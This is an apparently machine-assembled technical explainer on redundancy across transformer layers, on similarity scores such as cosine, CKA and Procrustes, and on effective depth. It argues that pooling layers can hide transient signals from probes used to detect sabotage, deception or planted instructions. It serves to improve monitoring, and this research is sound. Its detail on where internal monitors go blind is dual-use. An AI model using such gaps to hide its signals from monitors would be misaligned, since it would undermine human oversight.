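# Redundancy across the layers of the residual stream, and what pooling layers hides

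## How layers write to the residual stream

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes in a text and gives a probability for every piece of text that might come next. The text passes through a stack of layers, about a dozen in small models and around a hundred in some of the largest. Each layer adds to the vectors it receives from the layer before, so the vectors at neighbouring layers are very similar. Engineers use this similarity to delete layers and make models cheaper to run, and researchers who monitor a model's internals use it to merge many layers into one summary. Both practices assume that neighbouring layers hold much the same information. This is often true, but two vectors can be similar overall and still differ in the small part needed for monitoring.

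### Tokens, layers and the running vector

A model cuts its text into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. It then looks up an embedding for each token, a vector of several hundred numbers in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, a running vector at that token's position. Every layer reads from the residual stream and adds to it. After the last layer, an output layer turns the vector at each position into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and a final step converts the scores into probabilities.

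Each layer has two sublayers, attention and a small feed-forward network called the multilayer perceptron (MLP). *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) describes attention as moving information between tokens and the MLP as processing each position independently. At a given position, attention reads the running vectors there and at all earlier positions, and adds a weighted mixture of what it reads. In "The dog that bit the postman ran away", only attention can bring information about the dog to the position of "ran", where the MLP can then process it.

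*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) introduced the now common picture of the residual stream as a shared communication channel. Layers communicate only through the stream, which does no processing of its own. It is the sum of the original embedding and everything the layers have written so far, so a layer near the top can use what a layer near the bottom wrote without the layers in between having to copy it forward.

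### The pre-norm equations

Most current language models normalise the running vector each time a sublayer reads it, which is the "pre-norm" arrangement. Write h_(l−1) for the vector that enters layer l. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, set out the layer's work in four steps, given here with slightly different symbols:

- a_l = Attention_l(Norm(h_(l−1))): the attention sublayer reads the normalised vector, along with those at earlier positions.
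- u_l = h_(l−1) + a_l: the model adds the result to the running vector.
- m_l = MLP_l(Norm(u_l)): the MLP reads the new vector, again after normalisation.
- h_l = u_l + m_l: the model adds that result too.

Norm brings a vector to a standard length. The usual version, RMSNorm, divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each entry by a learned constant. The model normalizes only the copy that goes into the sublayer and does not rescale the running vector itself.

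Two quantities need separate names. The state h_l is the running vector after layer l. The update f_l = a_l + m_l is what layer l added, so that h_l = h_(l−1) + f_l. Many disagreements about redundancy come from confusing them, because states can be nearly identical at layers whose updates have little in common. (Some authors count every sublayer as a layer of its own. Here a layer always means the attention sublayer and the MLP together.)

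Applying the last equation over and over, from the first layer to the last layer L, gives

h_L = h_0 + f_1 + f_2 + ... + f_L.

The final state is the embedding plus every update, each with a weight of one. According to *Attention Residuals* (Kimi Team, 2026), each layer therefore receives "a single compressed state" and cannot look up the output of a particular earlier layer.

According to *Depth Memory* (González-Martínez, Nazari and colleagues, 2026), this way of carrying information through a network has stayed largely the same since residual networks appeared in 2016. It has recently begun to change. *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) describes models that carry several parallel streams and remix them at every layer before adding the new output. Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters and 93 layers, uses attention residuals, in which learned, input-dependent weights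 set how much each earlier output counts (Sebastian Raschka, *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*). The plain sum does not hold as written in either design. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026), a study of multi-stream models, notes that most interpretability techniques assume one stream and do not transfer directly. The equations here describe the plain design.

### What adds and what does not

The sum is exact for every input, and it is easy to read too much into it. It means that the writes add: whatever layer 3 put into the stream is still there as a term at layer 30, unless some later layer has written its negative. It does not mean that the layers' effects on the output add. Each update is a function of the state that the layer received,

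f_l = F_l(h_0 + f_1 + ... + f_(l−1)),

and F_l is nonlinear. The normalisation divides by a length that depends on the whole sum, attention computes its weights from the states, and the MLP applies a nonlinear function to each of its neurons. Elhage and colleagues could expand small attention-only models into separate paths from input to output, but they point out that the MLP's activation function blocks the same treatment there. So when an experimenter removes layer 1, the sum loses f_1, and every later update may change as well. Csordás and colleagues measure exactly this knock-on effect by skipping one layer and comparing each later update with its original value.

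Something similar happens at the output, where the logits are W·Norm(h_L) and W is the matrix of the output layer. *Diversity of Transformer Layers* (2025) writes the normalisation as a scaling factor s, so the logits can be expanded into a sum with one share for each module. These shares correctly describe what each layer contributed on a given input. But s depends on the length of the complete sum, so changing one update rescales the share of every other. The decomposition therefore poorly predicts what the model would do without one of its layers.

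### A three-layer example

As an example, we follow one position in two texts through a model with three layers and a running vector of two numbers. The token at this position is the same in both texts, so both start from h_0 = (2, 0). In the first text, an earlier sentence contains a cue, which the attention sublayer of layer 1 picks up. The second text lacks the cue. To keep the arithmetic short, we assume that layers 2 and 3 respond only to the state at this position and that the learned constants in the normalisation are one.

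| | Update, cue present | State, cue present | Update, cue absent | State, cue absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | – | (2, 0) | – | (2, 0) |
| Layer 1 | (1, 2) | (3, 2) | (1, 0) | (3, 0) |
| Layer 2 | (1, −2) | (4, 0) | (1, 0) | (4, 0) |
| Layer 3 | (1, 0) | (5, 0) | (1, 0) | (5, 0) |

When the cue is present, layer 1 writes (1, 2) to the residual stream and layer 2 writes (1, −2), so the two writes sum to (2, 0).

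Suppose the first number records the kind of token, positive for nouns and negative for verbs, and keeps its sign from the embedding to the last layer. This is a persistent signal, meaning information that stays in the residual stream, in the same direction, over many layers. The second number carries a transient signal, meaning information that is present at one or a few layers until a later layer removes or overwrites it. After layer 2 the states for the two texts are identical, so no instrument that reads only h_2 or h_3 at this position can tell the texts apart. The cue may still have affected the model's output, because layer 2 at later positions can attend to h_1 at this position and copy the cue there.

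The same numbers show how comparing states and comparing updates can give opposite impressions of two layers. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions. In the first text, it is 0.83 between the states h_1 and h_2 but −0.6 between the updates f_1 and f_2. The states are therefore similar, even though layer 2's update largely works against layer 1's.

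Skipping layer 1 in the first text gives a final state of (4, 0). Subtracting layer 1's update from the original final state would instead give (5, 0) − (1, 2) = (4, −2). The results differ because layer 2 now receives (2, 0), which normalises to (1.41, 0), as does (3, 0) in the text without the cue. Layer 2 therefore has nothing to cancel and writes (1, 0), and layer 3 adds (1, 0) as before.

There are reasons to expect this kind of removal in real models. An MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons in earlier layers outnumber the stream's dimensions by 100 to 1. Space in the stream should therefore be scarce. Elhage and colleagues also saw hints of neurons and attention heads that read information and write out its negative, which they call "memory management". Their evidence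 was tentative, but in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) have since found that neighbouring layers partly undo each other's updates in five of seven open model families.

### Reading the stream, and why people pool layers

One of the two main tools researchers use to read the residual stream is the probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property from a model's activations, such as whether a statement is true. The simplest probe compares a weighted sum of the activation vector's entries with a threshold. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a wave of such work between 2016 and 2019, when researchers tested whether properties such as syntactic categories or sentence length could be recovered from a layer's activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but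 not that the model uses it. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) lists the fact that probing is correlational among the standing criticisms of the method. In the three-layer example, a probe on h_1 could detect the cue perfectly, but a probe on h_2 could only guess.

The other tool, the sparse autoencoder, needs no labels. It rewrites an activation vector x as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

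z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc), x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec.

Training pushes the reconstruction x̂ towards x while keeping most entries of z at zero. A latent is a direction, given by one column of W_dec, together with its strength in z. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) released dictionaries of roughly 16,000 to a million latents for Google's Gemma 3 models, with targets of between 10 and 150 latents active at a time.

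Probes and sparse autoencoders normally work on one layer each, and a model has dozens. Pooling across layers merges the activations of several layers into one summary, most simply by averaging them. Concatenation instead places the vectors side by side, so each layer keeps its own coordinates and the result grows with every layer included. Probe outputs can also be merged instead of activations. Some of the sabotage and deception detectors in *Telling FIBS* (2026) apply a separate probe to each of six layers and average the six scores.

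The most obvious reason to pool layers is to save storage. *Llama Scope* (2024), which trained sparse autoencoders on Llama 3.1 8B, reports that a token of text takes 2 bytes, while the activation vector for that token at one point in the model takes about 8,000. Storing the vectors from all 32 layers takes roughly 260,000 bytes per token, but storing only their average takes about 8,000. The first *Gemma Scope* (2024), which covered every layer and sublayer of two models and some layers of a third, required saving about 20 pebibytes of activations, or more than 20 million gigabytes.

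Compute and training effort multiply in the same way. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes one autoencoder per layer as the standard approach, so a developer repeats the whole training process for each layer. Two alternatives share an autoencoder across layers without merging the layers' vectors. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) trains a single autoencoder on the states of all layers, treating each state as a separate training example. *Group-SAE* (2024) trains one autoencoder per group of layers, on the grounds that nearby layers hold rather redundant information. A monitor built from probes has the same problem on a smaller scale, because each layer it covers separately requires training and running another classifier.

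Pooling also seems to avoid the awkward choice of a layer. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026), on detecting hallucinations, reports that the best layer changes with the model, the dataset and the evaluation setup. In one setup, the median best layer was 58% of the way up the network for a set of trivia questions and 83% for medical ones. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) trained probes to detect whether a model had been exposed to instructions planted in the material it was reading. The best depth differed across eight models, and probes worked well over a broad range of layers in some models but only a narrow range in others.

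That last difference matters a lot for pooling. When a signal spans a broad range of layers, neighbouring layers repeat one another and pooling them loses little. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026), for example, probes detected failures about equally well from two adjacent layers and from three, with a gain smaller than the measurement uncertainty. When the signal spans only a narrow range, most of the averaged layers contribute nothing to it but still take their share of the weight. Averaging the states after the three layers in the example shrinks the trace of the cue to a third of its size, and a real model may have eighty layers. When does pooling lose information, and can anyone tell in advance, without already knowing which layers carry the signal?

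## Measuring how alike two layers are

One way to judge in advance whether layers can be pooled is to measure how similar their states are. Researchers run a model on a collection of text, record every token's state at two layers, and compute a similarity score. They use several different scores, which can give completely different results for the same pair of layers.

The matrix H contains the states at the earlier layer, with one row per token and one column per coordinate of the residual stream. H′ contains the states of the same tokens, in the same order, at the later layer.

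### Comparing each token with itself

The simplest score is the cosine similarity between a token's two states, averaged over tokens:

cos(h, h′) = h·h′ / (‖h‖ ‖h′‖).

Cosine similarity does not depend on the length of either vector, so a layer that merely doubled every state would score 1, but it is affected by any vector that all tokens share. If a token's state is (2, 1) at one layer and (−2, −1) at the other, the cosine is −1. Adding (20, 0) to every state at both layers changes this token's states to (22, 1) and (18, −1) and raises the cosine to 0.995, although the part that distinguishes this token from others has still reversed. Subtracting each layer's mean state first, called mean-centring, brings the score back to −1.

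A second score follows one coordinate at a time. For coordinate j, it is the correlation over tokens between column j of H and column j of H′:

r_j = cov(H_j, H′_j) / (σ(H_j) σ(H′_j)).

Correlation already subtracts the mean and divides by the spread σ, so a coordinate with huge values counts no more than any other. But correlation can miss the loss of information that a probe reads, because that information usually lies along a direction that combines many coordinates, and each may hardly change when the information disappears.

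### Comparing the arrangement of tokens

Linear CKA (centered kernel alignment) works differently. With both matrices mean-centred,

CKA(H, H′) = ‖H′ᵀH‖_F² / (‖HᵀH‖_F ‖H′ᵀH′‖_F),

where ‖·‖_F² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed it for comparing neural networks. They showed that the numerator equals a comparison of two tables, one per layer, listing the dot product between every pair of tokens. CKA is therefore high when tokens that lie close together at one layer also lie close together at the other, wherever in the space they are.

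CKA gives 1 for H and −H because reversing every state flips the sign of H′ᵀH, and squaring removes the sign. A rotation Q has no effect either, since the dot products between the rows of HQ are HQQᵀHᵀ = HHᵀ. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026) state the general rule in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* that CKA equals 1 exactly when one layer is a rotated and uniformly rescaled copy of the other, with reflections counted as rotations.

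Kornblith and colleagues wanted this property because they were comparing separately trained networks, whose coordinates need not match. But two layers of one model do share coordinates, and both probes and averaging rely on them. H and −H have a perfect CKA score, yet their average is zero for every token, so a perfect score doesn't guarantee that two layers can be averaged without losing information.

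Procrustes similarity also allows for rotation. It looks for the rotation that brings H as close as possible to H′ and scores the fit. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, use the corresponding distance, which for matrices scaled to ‖·‖_F = 1 is 2 − 2s, where

s = ‖H′ᵀH‖_* / (‖H‖_F ‖H′‖_F).

Here ‖·‖_* is the sum of the matrix's singular values, each of which measures how strongly the two layers vary together along one matched direction. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) points out that CKA adds up the squares of these values, while Procrustes adds up the values themselves. A matched direction with ten times the singular value of another therefore counts a hundred times as much in CKA's numerator, but only ten times as much in the Procrustes numerator.

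The most permissive score allows any linear map B, including one that stretches some directions and deletes others. It is the share of the later layer's variance that the best map from the earlier layer explains:

R² = 1 − min_B ‖H′ − HB‖_F² / ‖H′‖_F².

This score measures only how well the earlier layer predicts the later one, so it stays at 1 when the later layer has lost information that the earlier one held. It also needs many tokens. Kornblith and colleagues proved that a score unaffected by every invertible linear map cannot distinguish representations that have at least as many dimensions as there are examples. For a stream with 4,096 dimensions, a perfect R² from 4,000 tokens is generally not evidence that the layers are alike.

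A small example shows how far the scores can diverge. Let H hold four tokens, (2, 1), (2, −1), (−2, 1) and (−2, −1). The first number in each pair separates nouns from verbs, and the second is positive when a cue is present and negative when it is absent.

| Change from H to H′ | Mean cosine | Correlation of coordinates 1 and 2 | Linear CKA | Procrustes | R² of H′ from H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
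| Every state reversed | −1 | −1, −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rotation by 90° | 0 | 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cue reversed | 0.60 | 1, −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cue doubled | 0.95 | 1, 1 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 1 |
| Cue erased | 0.89 | 1, undefined | 0.97 | 0.89 | 1 |

CKA is higher when the cue is erased (0.97) than when it doubles in strength (0.86), even though only erasing it would ruin a probe. The R² for predicting H′ from H is 1 in every row. The loss shows up only in the R² for predicting H from H′, which is 0.8 when the cue is erased.

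### What the scores show in language models

Neighbouring layers of real models look very similar on nearly all of these measures. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, which trained one sparse autoencoder on all layers, also measured the mean-centred cosine between adjacent layers over 10 million tokens and found that it rises with model size. Centring removes the shared mean, so this is a stricter test than raw cosine. The paper gives the growing length of the states as its reason for centring, but cosine already ignores length.

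Individual coordinates persist too. Fernando and Guitchounts (2025), in *Transformer Dynamics*, recorded the residual stream at the last token of 1,000 short Wikipedia passages in Llama 3.1 8B, before each attention sublayer and each MLP. For most of the 4,096 coordinates, the correlation from one recording point to the next was above 0.8 even in the earliest layers, and it grew with depth. The stream carries every coordinate forward by addition, so small updates will leave each one correlated with its earlier value. Fernando and Guitchounts still found the result surprising, because nothing in the architecture singles out individual coordinates. Each correlation spans only half a layer, and a whole layer can change a coordinate more than either half does.

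In *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024) tested linear maps between adjacent layers in GPT, LLaMA, OPT, BLOOM and other models, and reported a score of 0.99. They call it a Procrustes similarity, and Gahtan and colleagues repeat the label. But the formula allows any linear map, so the score is the R² above, and a high value is much easier to reach than it would be if only rotations were allowed.

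The score fell considerably when Razzhigaev and colleagues subtracted the old state and tested only the update. They attribute the high original score partly to the small size of the updates. If B copies the old state, the update is the only unexplained part, so when the updates make up 1% of the new state's squared length, R² is at least 0.99, whatever the layer computes.

In the same paper, two scores moved in opposite directions. Razzhigaev and colleagues trained small models with an extra penalty that pushed the cosine between neighbouring layers towards 1, and the linearity score dropped at every layer. The larger model's average on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, rose from 43.3 to 46.1. The researchers suggest that the model compensated for the enforced similarity with more nonlinear processing, but they did not test this.

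The choice of score also affects which layers appear to belong together. *How Redundant is the Transformer Stack in Speech Representation Models?* (Dorszewski, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2025) found two blocks of similar layers in the speech models wav2vec2 and wavLM, and the blocks stood out more clearly in CKA than in cosine similarity. This would happen if the states rotated gradually from layer to layer, because rotation lowers cosine similarity but does not change CKA.

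The main exceptions are at the two ends of the network. Fernando and Guitchounts found the lowest cosines in the early layers. Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues computed CKA in BERT and XLNet, two older 12-layer models, on about 44,000 tokens of news text (*Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models*, 2020). Adjacent layers were very similar except for the last pair, which scored much lower. Dalvi and colleagues speculate that the final layer specialises in the training task while the layers below encode more general knowledge of language. Pooling therefore calls for more care with the first few layers and the last than with the middle, where the scores are highest. But those high scores partly reflect things that have little to do with the text.

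### What distorts the scores

The first distortion comes from the mean that the states share. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) averaged the states for each type of token and measured how far these averages lie from their common centre. In GPT-2, the centre's distance from the origin grows from 35 to 379 across the layers. At the last layer, a typical token type lies only 0.3 times that distance from the centre. Two vectors with a common part of length 1 and unrelated parts of length 0.3 have a cosine of 1/(1 + 0.09), or about 0.92. Two tokens that share nothing but this centre would therefore look nearly identical, and so would two layers whose means point the same way.

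Averaging over the tokens of a passage makes this worse. *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* (2026) models each state as a fixed mean plus random noise. Averaging n tokens keeps the mean and shrinks the noise by a factor of √n, so longer passages get higher cosines just because they are longer.

The second distortion comes from a few very large values, usually at the first token of the text. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines a "massive activation" as a value above 100 that is also at least roughly 1,000 times the median of its layer. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest is about 2,600, against a median of 0.2. The model's massive activations occur in two fixed coordinates, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. They appear at layer 2 and stay almost constant until layer 30.

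Sun and colleagues then set these values to zero, which destroyed the model's ability to predict text. Replacing each value with its average over 100 texts made almost no difference. The model needs the values, but they are practically the same for every input, so the similarity they create between layers is real but carries almost no information about the text.

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, traced the jump to a single layer in each model they examined. In Qwen3-4B, the first token's state after that layer hardly changes from layer to layer or from one input to another. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, narrowed the cause to one coordinate of the input to one MLP. According to *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), a different arrangement of the normalisation can suppress the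 effect.

One such token can make a whole layer look simple. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, proved a lower bound on how much of a text's total squared length lies along a single direction. If M is the squared length of the first token's state and R the sum of the squared lengths of all the others, the share p satisfies

p ≥ (M + αR) / (M + R),

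where α, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the other states align with the first. Suppose a text has 100 other tokens, each with a state of length 1, and the first token's state has length 100. Then M = 10,000 and R = 100, and even with α = 0 one direction holds at least 99% of the total.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues checked this on 7,500 school mathematics problems in six models with between 410 million and 8 billion parameters. The first token's length rose by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, typically within the first few layers. At the same point the states became compressed, with a few directions holding nearly all of the squared length. The compression lasted from roughly 20% to 85% of the network's depth and eased in the last layers as the lengths evened out. When they removed the first layer's MLP output at the first token in Llama 3 8B, the compression did not develop. This is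 strong evidence that the first token causes it. It also means the "compressed" middle layers may still hold varied information at every other position, because the bound depends almost entirely on one row of the matrix.

A single very large state can drastically change similarity scores. If the first of 1,000 tokens has a state of length 1,000 at both layers, and the other 999 have states of length 1 that are unrelated between the layers, CKA comes out above 0.999. Mean cosine weights every token equally, so it stays near zero if the states are not mean-centred. However, the large state shifts the mean by a vector of length 1, so subtracting the mean adds the same vector to all the ordinary tokens at both layers and raises their cosines from about 0 to about 0.5. Mean-centring helps only if the first token is left out of the mean.

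In other setups the distortion lowers the score. Gahtan and colleagues averaged the states over each passage before computing CKA, then summarised the similarity of all layers in one number, the effective depth. The length of the first token's state peaked at 310 times its normal level in Llama-3.1-8B and 11 times in Gemma-3-12B. Excluding that token made Llama's layers look more alike, as did scaling every token's state to the same length in Gemma. Interpreting a language model's similarity score is therefore hard without knowing how the first token was treated.

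The third distortion remains even without extreme tokens, because a few directions usually vary far more than the rest. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) found that between one and five coordinates accounted for the variation in cosine similarity in the models tested. Removing just one often changed which pairs of tokens looked similar, although these coordinates did not drive the models' behaviour. The paper recommends standardising, or rescaling every coordinate to the same spread, before comparing.

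CKA is especially vulnerable because of the squaring. *Geometric Stability* (2026) generated artificial data whose variance falls off steadily from one direction to the next, then deleted only the direction with the most variance. Similarity to the original fell from 1 to 0.27 under CKA and to 0.39 under Procrustes, so the deleted direction had counted for more than all the others combined.

### What a similarity of 0.99 can hide

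Ding and colleagues tested how this affects a probe. They deleted principal components, the directions ranked by how much the states vary along them, from the last layer of BERT, starting with the smallest. They compared the resulting change with the distance between two BERT models trained from different random starting points. Measured by CKA, the change did not exceed that distance until 97% of the components were gone. By then, the accuracy of a probe for positive or negative sentiment had fallen from 80% to 63%, where guessing gives 50%. Measured by Procrustes, the change exceeded the distance sooner, at about 85% of the components, but the probe's accuracy had already fallen to 70%.

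Two layers can have a near-perfect similarity score even when a probe is useless on the second. Suppose a state has 1,000 independent coordinates, each with a standard deviation of 1. Every coordinate shifts up by 0.1 when a cue is present and down by 0.1 when it is absent. The next layer removes this shift and changes nothing else.

The cue makes up 10 of the 1,010 units of squared length in a typical state, or 1%. The cosine between the two layers is about 0.995, and so is the correlation of each coordinate. The later layer explains 99% of the earlier one's variance. Yet a probe that adds up all the coordinates at the earlier layer separates the two cases by 6.3 standard deviations and classifies 99.9% of tokens correctly. At the later layer, no probe can do better than chance.

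CKA does somewhat better here, at 0.945, because the cue happens to lie along the direction with the most variance. Adding an identical coordinate with a standard deviation of 100 to both layers raises CKA above 0.99999, but the probe remains just as useless.

The cue in this example is large, because it holds 1% of the variance, while the average direction in a stream with 4,096 dimensions holds about 0.02%. How well a probe can separate the two cases depends on the gap between them relative to the scatter along the same direction, and none of the similarity scores measures that.

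The missing 1% can also be concentrated in a few tokens. If a layer leaves 99 of every 100 tokens unchanged and turns the other one by 90 degrees, the mean cosine is again 0.99. Razzhigaev and colleagues saw signs of something similar in OPT-1.3B, where the linear map fitted most tokens well at some layers but fitted a few badly. They suspect that these rare tokens strongly influence the model's behaviour. They could be the only tokens that matter for a monitor meant to detect a rare event, such as a planted instruction.

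## How much similarity addition alone produces

Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, h_l = h_(l−1) + f_l, so neighbouring layers are partly similar whatever they compute. Layer 32 receives the sum of everything the first 31 layers wrote, and adding one more term to a long sum changes it only slightly. To interpret a cosine of 0.98 between neighbouring layers, we need to know what the cosine would be if the layers' updates had nothing in common.

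### The orthogonal-update baseline

Suppose that the stream starts from zero, that every update has the same length a, and that every update is at right angles to all the others. Right angles are a reasonable stand-in for "nothing in common", because two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero. For a layer l that comes before a layer m,

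h_l · h_m = (f_1 + ... + f_l) · (f_1 + ... + f_m) = l a².

The product of two different updates is zero, so only the l updates that appear in both sums contribute, with a² each. By the same reasoning, the two states have lengths √l a and √m a, which gives

cos(h_l, h_m) = l a² / (√l a × √m a) = √(l/m).

Layers 31 and 32 therefore have a cosine of √(31/32) = 0.984, although everything layer 32 added was new. Layers 1 and 2 have a cosine of only 0.71, so the similarity between neighbours rises with depth even when every layer adds the same amount. The low cosines that Fernando and Guitchounts found in the early layers of Llama 3.1 8B are thus partly what we would expect from addition alone. Distant layers remain dissimilar, with a cosine of 0.18 between layers 1 and 32. If the stream starts from an embedding instead of zero, all these cosines rise, because every state then contains the embedding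 too.

CKA compares how states vary over many inputs, so it needs a slightly different assumption. Let every layer's updates vary with the same covariance matrix Σ, and let the updates of different layers be uncorrelated. The states at layer l then have covariance lΣ, and so does the pairing of layer l with a later layer m, because the two share exactly l updates. Hence

CKA(h_l, h_m) = ‖lΣ‖_F² / (‖lΣ‖_F ‖mΣ‖_F) = l/m.

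For layers 31 and 32 this is 0.969.

### Effective depth and its reference value

Gahtan and colleagues define the effective depth as

D_eff = L / (1 + 2 Σ_k (1 − k/L) ρ(k)), with k running from 1 to L − 1.

Here ρ(k) is the average CKA over all pairs of layers that are k apart. There are L − k such pairs, so (1 − k/L) ρ(k) is the sum of their CKA values divided by L. If we fill an L × L table with the CKA between every pair of layers, with ones on the diagonal, the effective depth is 1 divided by the average entry. It is 1 when every pair of layers has a CKA of 1, and L when every pair has a CKA of 0.

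In the baseline, a two-layer model has the table entries 1, 1/2, 1/2 and 1. Their average is 3/4, so the effective depth is 4/3, or about 1.33. With four layers, the six pairs have CKA values of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, 2/3, 2/4 and 3/4, which add up to 3. Each pair appears twice in the table and the diagonal adds 4, so the 16 entries sum to 10 and the effective depth is 16/10, or 1.6.

The general case works the same way. In row m, the entries to the left of the diagonal add up to (1 + 2 + ... + (m − 1))/m = (m − 1)/2. Summed over all rows this makes L(L − 1)/4, the other half of the table doubles it, and the diagonal adds L. The total is L(L + 1)/2, so

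D_eff = L² / (L(L + 1)/2) = 2L/(L + 1).

This reference value never reaches 2. It is 1.94 for 32 layers and 1.97 for 64.

In the baseline, every layer writes the same amount, in a direction no other layer uses, and the effective depth is still below 2. An effective depth of 1.5 in a 32-layer model therefore does not mean that 30 layers are idle. Dividing the effective depth by the number of layers makes the result look even worse, because that ratio must shrink as models get deeper.

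Gahtan and colleagues confirmed this on artificial data with 32 layers. When they made the states orthogonal, the effective depth was 31.9, so the measure can detect when all the layers differ. When they made only the updates orthogonal and added them up, the effective depth was between 1.0 and 1.8, depending on how large the updates were relative to the state.

### What sixteen models show

Gahtan and colleagues then measured sixteen open models on 10,000 passages of educational web text. They cut each passage at 512 tokens before averaging its states. The gap in the table is the distance below the reference, divided by the reference.

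| Models | Layers | Effective depth | Reference | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 70M to 1.4B | 6–24 | 1.23–1.46 | 1.71–1.92 | 23–28% |
| OLMo-2, 1B to 13B | 16–40 | 1.12–1.18 | 1.88–1.95 | 40–41% |
| Qwen3.5, 0.8B to 27B | 24–64 | 1.08–1.34 | 1.92–1.97 | 32–44% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 1.47 | 1.94 | 24% |
| Mistral-7B | 32 | 1.54 | 1.94 | 21% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 48 | 2.30 | 1.96 | −18% |

Fifteen of the sixteen models fall below the reference, so their layers are more alike than addition alone would make them. Still, addition alone would produce much of the similarity between adjacent layers. Their average CKA in a 32-layer model is 0.90 in the baseline, compared with 0.96 to 0.99 in the five 32-layer models in the study. The excess is larger for distant layers. In Qwen3.5-2B, the average CKA over the whole table is about 0.93, compared with 0.52 in the baseline.

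To find the source of the excess, Gahtan and colleagues replaced the idealised assumptions with measured values, a few at a time. They first gave the updates their real sizes but kept them uncorrelated, then also included the embedding. Every model still fell short of these two references, by 17% to 77%, and for fifteen models the gap grew. The gap probably grew because updates get longer with depth, so recent writes dominate the later states and distant layers should look less alike than in the equal-size baseline.

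The remaining explanation for the excess similarity is correlation between updates. In the six models for which the paper reports it, the average CKA between the updates of adjacent layers ranged from 0.60 to 0.85. When the reference included the measured similarity between updates, the real states in all sixteen models were more varied than it predicted, by 3% to 89%. Correlation between updates therefore more than accounts for the excess.

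CKA ignores whether updates are positively or negatively correlated, which may explain the overshoot. If two layers' updates have the same covariance Σ and a cross-covariance of cΣ, where c can be positive or negative, the CKA between the updates is c², while the CKA between the states is (1 + c)/2. When c is 0.6, the second layer partly repeats the first, and when c is −0.6, it partly cancels the first. The CKA between the updates is 0.36 in both cases, but the CKA between the states is 0.8 with repetition and 0.2 with cancellation. A reference built from CKA values alone has to treat cancellation as repetition, so it predicts states that are too similar.

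### Trained and untrained networks

The layers of an untrained model with random weights are also highly similar. Gahtan and colleagues compared nine trained models with untrained copies of the same architecture and found that the effective depth ratio, D_eff/L, differed by at most 0.018 in each pair. They conclude that architecture and initialisation largely set the scale of effective depth and that training shifts it modestly.

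Dividing by L makes those shifts look small. For a 32-layer model, the ratio can't fall below 0.031, and the reference is only 0.061. Training lowered the average entry in the CKA table from about 0.90 to 0.68 for Llama-3.1-8B and raised it from about 0.67 to roughly 0.9 for Qwen3.5-4B. Both changes are well outside the noise, because five random initialisations of the same architecture gave nearly identical values. All nine untrained networks were also below the orthogonal-update reference, so even similarity beyond that baseline isn't evidence that a model has learned anything.

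Intermediate checkpoints are consistent with this. OLMo-2-13B's gap stayed between 40% and 43% from its initial weights through 5 trillion tokens of training. OLMo-2-1B's gap was about 40% by its first available checkpoint, after 21 billion tokens. But Pythia-1.4B's gap shrank steadily, from 44% after 2 billion tokens to 26% after 300 billion. Gahtan and colleagues don't attribute the difference between the families to any one design choice. They could use only 25 of their 35 planned checkpoints.

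### Controls and limits

The first token's huge state distorts CKA and considerably affects these figures. When Gahtan and colleagues used only the second token's state instead of the passage average, the gap rose from 24% to 41% in Llama-3.1-8B but fell from 41% to 16% in Qwen3.5-9B. Scaling every token's state to the same length before averaging changed Gemma's gap from −17% to +34%, and removing the single direction with the most variance from each layer had a similar effect on Gemma. All sixteen models were below the reference after either of these last two corrections, and all but the six-layer Pythia-70M were below it with the second token alone.

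So the main finding still holds, but the size of the gap for a particular model and the ranking of model families both depend heavily on the method. Llama and OLMo-2-7B are 17 points apart in the table but nearly level once the token vectors are scaled to equal length.

Gemma's anomaly seems to develop during long training. An untrained Gemma-3-4B had a gap of 44%, and a 270-million-parameter version that the researchers trained briefly stayed at about 41%. In the released 4B, 12B and 27B models, switching off the normalisation of attention queries and keys made the anomaly much worse, which suggests that this normalisation limits it.

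Averaging over a passage is the most serious limitation for monitoring. A cue at one token out of 512 enters the average at 1/512 of its strength, so a layer could erase it without visibly changing the effective depth. CKA also ignores rotation and sign, so a low effective depth doesn't show that layers can be averaged safely. All the main results come from one collection of English web text and from models that predict the next token.

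### Growing states and shrinking shares

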